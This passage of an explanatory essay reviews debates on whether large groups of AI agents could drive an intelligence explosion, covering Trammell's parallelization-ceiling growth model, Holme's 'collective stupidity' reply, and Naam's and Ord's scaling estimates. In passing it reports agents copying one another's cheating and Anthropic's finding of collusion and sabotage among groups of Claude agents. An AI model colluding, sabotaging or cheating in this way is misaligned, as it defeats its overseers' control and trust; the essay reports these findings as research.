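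This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it does little to show that the disagreement has to be between separate agents. If one model can hold the debate by itself, a company may not need to pay for five. That would fit Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent with a team's whole budget does about as well as the team. The essay also presents MoltBook as an early glimpse of a society of agents, although most posts there get no reply.

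Evans and colleagues want people to design institutions for agents as carefully as they design the agents. A court can function whoever the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge does, and agents could fill defined roles in the same way. Governments would need their own AI systems to audit companies' systems. For example, a labour department's system might check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's system might check the labour department's.

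But courts also depend on the judge and the defendant being different people. If copies of one model fill both roles, they may share blind spots. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol was both an attacker and an analyst, and the analysts tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Separating the roles would probably offer more protection if different companies had trained the models.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, by the network scientist Petter Holme, is a friendly reply to the essay. Holme points out that groups can be more stupid than their members as well as cleverer, and he sees examples of group stupidity every day in public debate about AI. He suggests that the two effects might now roughly cancel out. On this view, humanity reached its present knowledge while collective intelligence was ahead, and agents that learned from this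 knowledge would hit the same "wall of stupidity" as people. One of his reasons is that science gets less and less for the money it spends.

Holme argues that the analogy with human society supports this view about as well as it supports superintelligence, so people should stop arguing from the analogy. He does not claim to know that the view is right. He also warns that those who promise a breakthrough often have a stake in it.

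The warning is fair, since most of the people making the case for groups in this dispute work for Google. Holme also suggested in March that both people and agents might have hit a wall for now, but that idea has held up less well, since by December AI systems had settled several famous problems in mathematics. However, mathematics is unusually well protected against collective stupidity, because Lean will reject a false lemma however many agents believe it. Groups without such a check have shown the behaviour Holme describes, for example when agents agreed on an opinion that copies of the same model did not normally choose, or copied one another's cheating.

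### Growth models with no limit on useful researchers

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often rely on a formula that economists developed to explain growth. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much work a chip can do with them, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ ÷ A^β

where k is a constant, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as fast, because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

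Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). When λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and under the formula A becomes infinite in a finite time. When they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

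Forecasters can use historical growth rates to estimate which of these applies. If A has grown at a steady rate, R^λ must have risen as fast as A^β, so λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. For example, if algorithms doubled in quality every year while research effort doubled every two years, λ would be twice β and the formula would predict an explosion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions this kind of model's assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. Under that assumption, if going from 10 to 20 researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast, so does going from one billion to two billion. Enough researchers could then make progress arbitrarily fast, starting today.

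Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard models were a reasonable approximation while the number of researchers grew slowly, but relying on them is much riskier when that number could grow a millionfold in a few years.

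### A ceiling that rises with technology

Trammell therefore adds a limit, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that helps a group divide research, coordinate it and put the results together again. If P is the amount of research effort that a group can use at once with the tools it has, then

useful research = the smaller of R and P

A simulator of the robot factory would raise P because engineers could test many changes at the same time. Better software for teams of agents would also raise it. OpenAI's staff did something similar in September when they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on. Amdahl's law, in its simplest form, treats the share of work that nobody can speed up as fixed, but better tools can shrink that share by raising P.

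Trammell describes three cases, which depend on how fast P rises. To compare them, suppose progress is proportional to useful research, and each doubling of algorithm quality makes further progress 1.5 times as hard but lets a company's chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes a year, and the company can use all its researchers at first.

| Case | Rise in P with each doubling of quality | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten | Result |
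|---|---|---|---|---|
| P keeps up with the number of researchers | 2 times or more | 0.9 months | 3.8 years | Explosion within 4 years |
| P falls behind the researchers but outpaces the difficulty | 1.6 times | 6.7 months | 7.6 years | Explosion within 16 years |
| P only just matches the difficulty | 1.5 times | 12 months | 10 years | Steady growth |

When P also doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last (1.5 ÷ 2), as in the standard model. When P rises by 1.6 times, each takes about 94% as long as the last, so the explosion still comes, but much later. When P rises by only 1.5 times, every doubling takes a year. That may be faster than when people did the research, because of automation, but progress does not keep accelerating.

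In this example, the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 separates steady growth from an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast P rises nearly that precisely. The formula's "explosion" also never ends, whereas real progress would eventually hit physical limits.

AI research faces this problem too. Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter can only be 0 or 1. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed for them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. Training a model is also a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

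Trammell does expect agents to be much easier to coordinate than people. P might therefore jump when AI takes over research from people. It would remain finite, though, and the number of agents could catch up with it again.

AI could also speed up research in ways that do not depend on how many agents there are. Each agent could become a better researcher, and agents would presumably not leave to found competing companies, as human researchers do. Future agents might also vary more in how they think than people do, though today's copies are much too alike. Trammell thinks that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

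He still considers a technological explosion likely, because he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. His argument is a strong criticism of forecasts that leave P out, but it does not show how high the ceiling is. The ceiling would already matter if a company could usefully employ only a few hundred agents with today's tools, but it would not matter for years if the company could employ a billion.

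To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up training with NanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. Researchers would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or take more effort to coordinate than they contribute. They would then improve the coordination software and see how far that point moves.

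The fixed period is meant to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, but it does so only partly. A group of 1,000 agents will probably get further than a group of ten, and will then find further improvements harder to make. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same training speed would be fairer. The experiment would also be a poor guide to research that needs large training runs, because thousands of agents can test changes to a small program without competing for chips.

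### Can agents learn to organise themselves?

How fast P rises depends partly on who has to organise the agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected people to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies, and had expected this to take time to work out. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) concludes that he was wrong. He writes that organising work turned out to be "just one more thing AI can learn to do", much as newer models learned to plan their own steps without elaborate prompts.

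If that is right, each better model also brings better coordination, and P could rise about as fast as the number of agents. Moonshot's training of an orchestrator and the roles that agents invented on OpenAI's message board also suggest this. But more capable models do not always cooperate better. In Yadav and colleagues' game, groups of o3 agents completed far fewer tasks than groups of the weaker o3-mini, because they often failed to share information.

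Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more specific weakness. Agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and result, but they do worse as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. In experiments with groups of Claude agents, the company found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. It also warns that habits harmless in one agent might add up to serious problems in a large group.

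This weakness could matter more for research than for most other work. A search for company board members can be split into clear requests, and Epoch AI thinks the same is true of most economically valuable tasks, especially if the agents can occasionally share information. Researchers on an open problem often cannot say in advance what they need from a colleague, so they have to notice when someone else's half-finished result changes their own plans. OpenAI's staff did part of this in September, when they saw that the Euler result had made Navier–Stokes more promising. Nobody has published a test of whether the agents would have noticed it themselves.

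### More speed, or harder problems?

Naam thinks that forecasts of an intelligence explosion greatly overestimate what large groups of agents can do. He agrees that adding agents speeds up work, but thinks the gains on harder problems may stop altogether. Without a breakthrough in how agents divide problems, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated discoveries on the hardest ones.

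One of his figures comes from inside OpenAI, where the number of AI tokens used per researcher grew to 124 times its earlier level, while the number of experiments per researcher grew to only 1.6 times. If the relationship were the same at every scale, doubling the tokens would bring about 7% more experiments. This is a good reason not to treat tokens as a measure of progress, but it is weaker evidence about groups of agents, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the number of chips per researcher presumably did not grow 124-fold. The extra tokens may also have made each experiment better.

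Naam also tentatively calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

His main evidence is two charts that compare the gains in real experiments with the gains that forecasts assume. The first goes up to 100 agents and the second up to a billion. To make the curves comparable, he scales each one so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. At a billion agents, the forecast gains are orders of magnitude larger than the gains extrapolated from the experiments.

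An extrapolation that long depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The table shows three simple curves in the same unit. In the first, performance grows with the square root of the number of agents. In the second, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. The third is the formula for effective team size with a fixed correlation of 0.57, the figure for small models that debated arithmetic problems.

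| Curve | 10 agents | 30 agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | about 14,600 |
| Same gain for every tenfold increase | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Levels off because of shared errors | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At 30 agents, where many of the experiments stop, the first two curves are close enough that noisy results might fit either. At a billion agents, they differ by a factor of about 1,600. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his estimates. His opponents have the same difficulty, because they also have to assume a curve.

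No group can score more than 100% on a test, so scores on any fixed test must eventually level off, even if the group could solve harder problems that the test leaves out.

However, there is a good reason to expect something like the second curve on hard problems. In many searches, the number of possibilities doubles with every extra step. Because 2³⁰ is about a billion, a billion agents that try everything can look only 30 steps further than one agent. Genewein and colleagues also argue against relying on computing power alone, because brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field. They say programs improved at chess and similar tasks by learning which possibilities to ignore. A large group would therefore gain most if its agents could tell one another which directions looked hopeless.

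In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) describes a more moderate estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord found that using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Four agents, for instance, needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

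Ord's range corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7 in the growth formula. If this range held for 10,000 agents, the group would match one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each member had. The 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes run would then equal between ten months and six years of work by one agent, compared with 100 years if the agents had lost nothing by working in parallel. This is another long extrapolation, and it assumes that one agent could make good use of so many tokens, which is difficult for current agents.

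Ord agrees with Naam that groups are mainly useful for speed, but his conclusion is less reassuring. He had hoped λ would be lower, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Whether a λ of 0.5 or 0.7 is high enough for an explosion depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both values produce an explosion if β is 0.4, but neither does if β is 0.8. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the returns to grow as agents learn to coordinate, and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents achieving more together than they could separately.

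Genewein and colleagues also count speed in their definition of superintelligence. A group of agents that could do only what experts can already do, but did a decade of that work in a year, would meet half of the definition. People would also struggle to keep pace with it, even if they could understand everything it produced. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to define superintelligence.

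Naam proposes to test his view with a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had newly released, and says which results would change his mind. A natural experiment uses differences that no researcher arranged, so its value depends on why they arose. Large groups of agents will seem to achieve less than they do if a company's staff assign the most agents to the hardest problems, and more than they do if staff add agents only once a problem looks promising, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

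The economist Noah Smith, who republished the post on the blog Noahpinion, found the argument interesting but was unsure how much it matters. Individual models are still improving quickly. Naam's claim is about copies of today's models, and a thousand copies of a much better model could solve problems that no number of today's models could.

Clark reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect AI scientists to lack laboratories and ways to test their ideas, rather than plausible ideas. The researchers suggest a market to match proposed experiments with scarce equipment. If they are right, the number of agents will matter less in much of science than either side assumes.

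### Where each side's evidence is thin

The experiments that support the sceptics were mostly small, and many used models that are now old. Kim and colleagues' teams shared about 4,800 tokens per attempt. If 10,000 agents wrote the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run, each wrote about 13 million, roughly 2,700 times what one of those whole teams used per attempt. A team that runs out of tokens after a few messages is poor evidence of what a team that can work for days could do. Many of the teams also had not been trained to work together.

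The evidence on the other side comes from runs at the right scale with much better models, but it consists of a few striking successes with nothing to compare them with. OpenAI moved agents to the Millennium problem that looked most promising, which was sensible if the goal was to solve one but is a poor way to find out what usually happens. Companies also have more reason to describe a run that solved a famous problem than one in which 10,000 agents achieved nothing.

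The successes are also concentrated in mathematics, where Lean can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failures. A group choosing a research strategy or a plan for a city has no such check, and producing more plans helps little if nobody can tell which is best.

Genewein and colleagues warn that AI may stop improving, or even get worse, if people cannot produce reliable feedback fast enough for systems that already outperform them. They suggest using AI to create and scale tests, but consider making such tests both general and safe an unsolved problem.

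People can sometimes make an open-ended task verifiable. Anthropic did this when it gave its agents an AI safety problem and a way to score the results, but people had to choose both the problem and the scoring method. A group of agents that could only work on problems someone else had made verifiable would not be superintelligent by a definition that covers virtually all tasks.

AI systems may also be unable to invent concepts, because they learn mainly from ideas that people have already had. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible barrier to superintelligence, but they argue that groups of systems might go far beyond human ability even if individual systems stay near it. That could be true of work that combines existing ideas, which includes a lot of science. Many copies of a model would still fail on a problem that needed a new concept if no copy could ever form one.

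The mathematics of 2026 gives mixed evidence. The quasi-Riemann proof turned out to need no new concepts. The chain of theta lifts that Claude suggested for the full Riemann hypothesis seems closer to a new idea, but it came from one mathematician working with the model, so it is better evidence of what such a partnership can do than of what thousands of agents can do by themselves.
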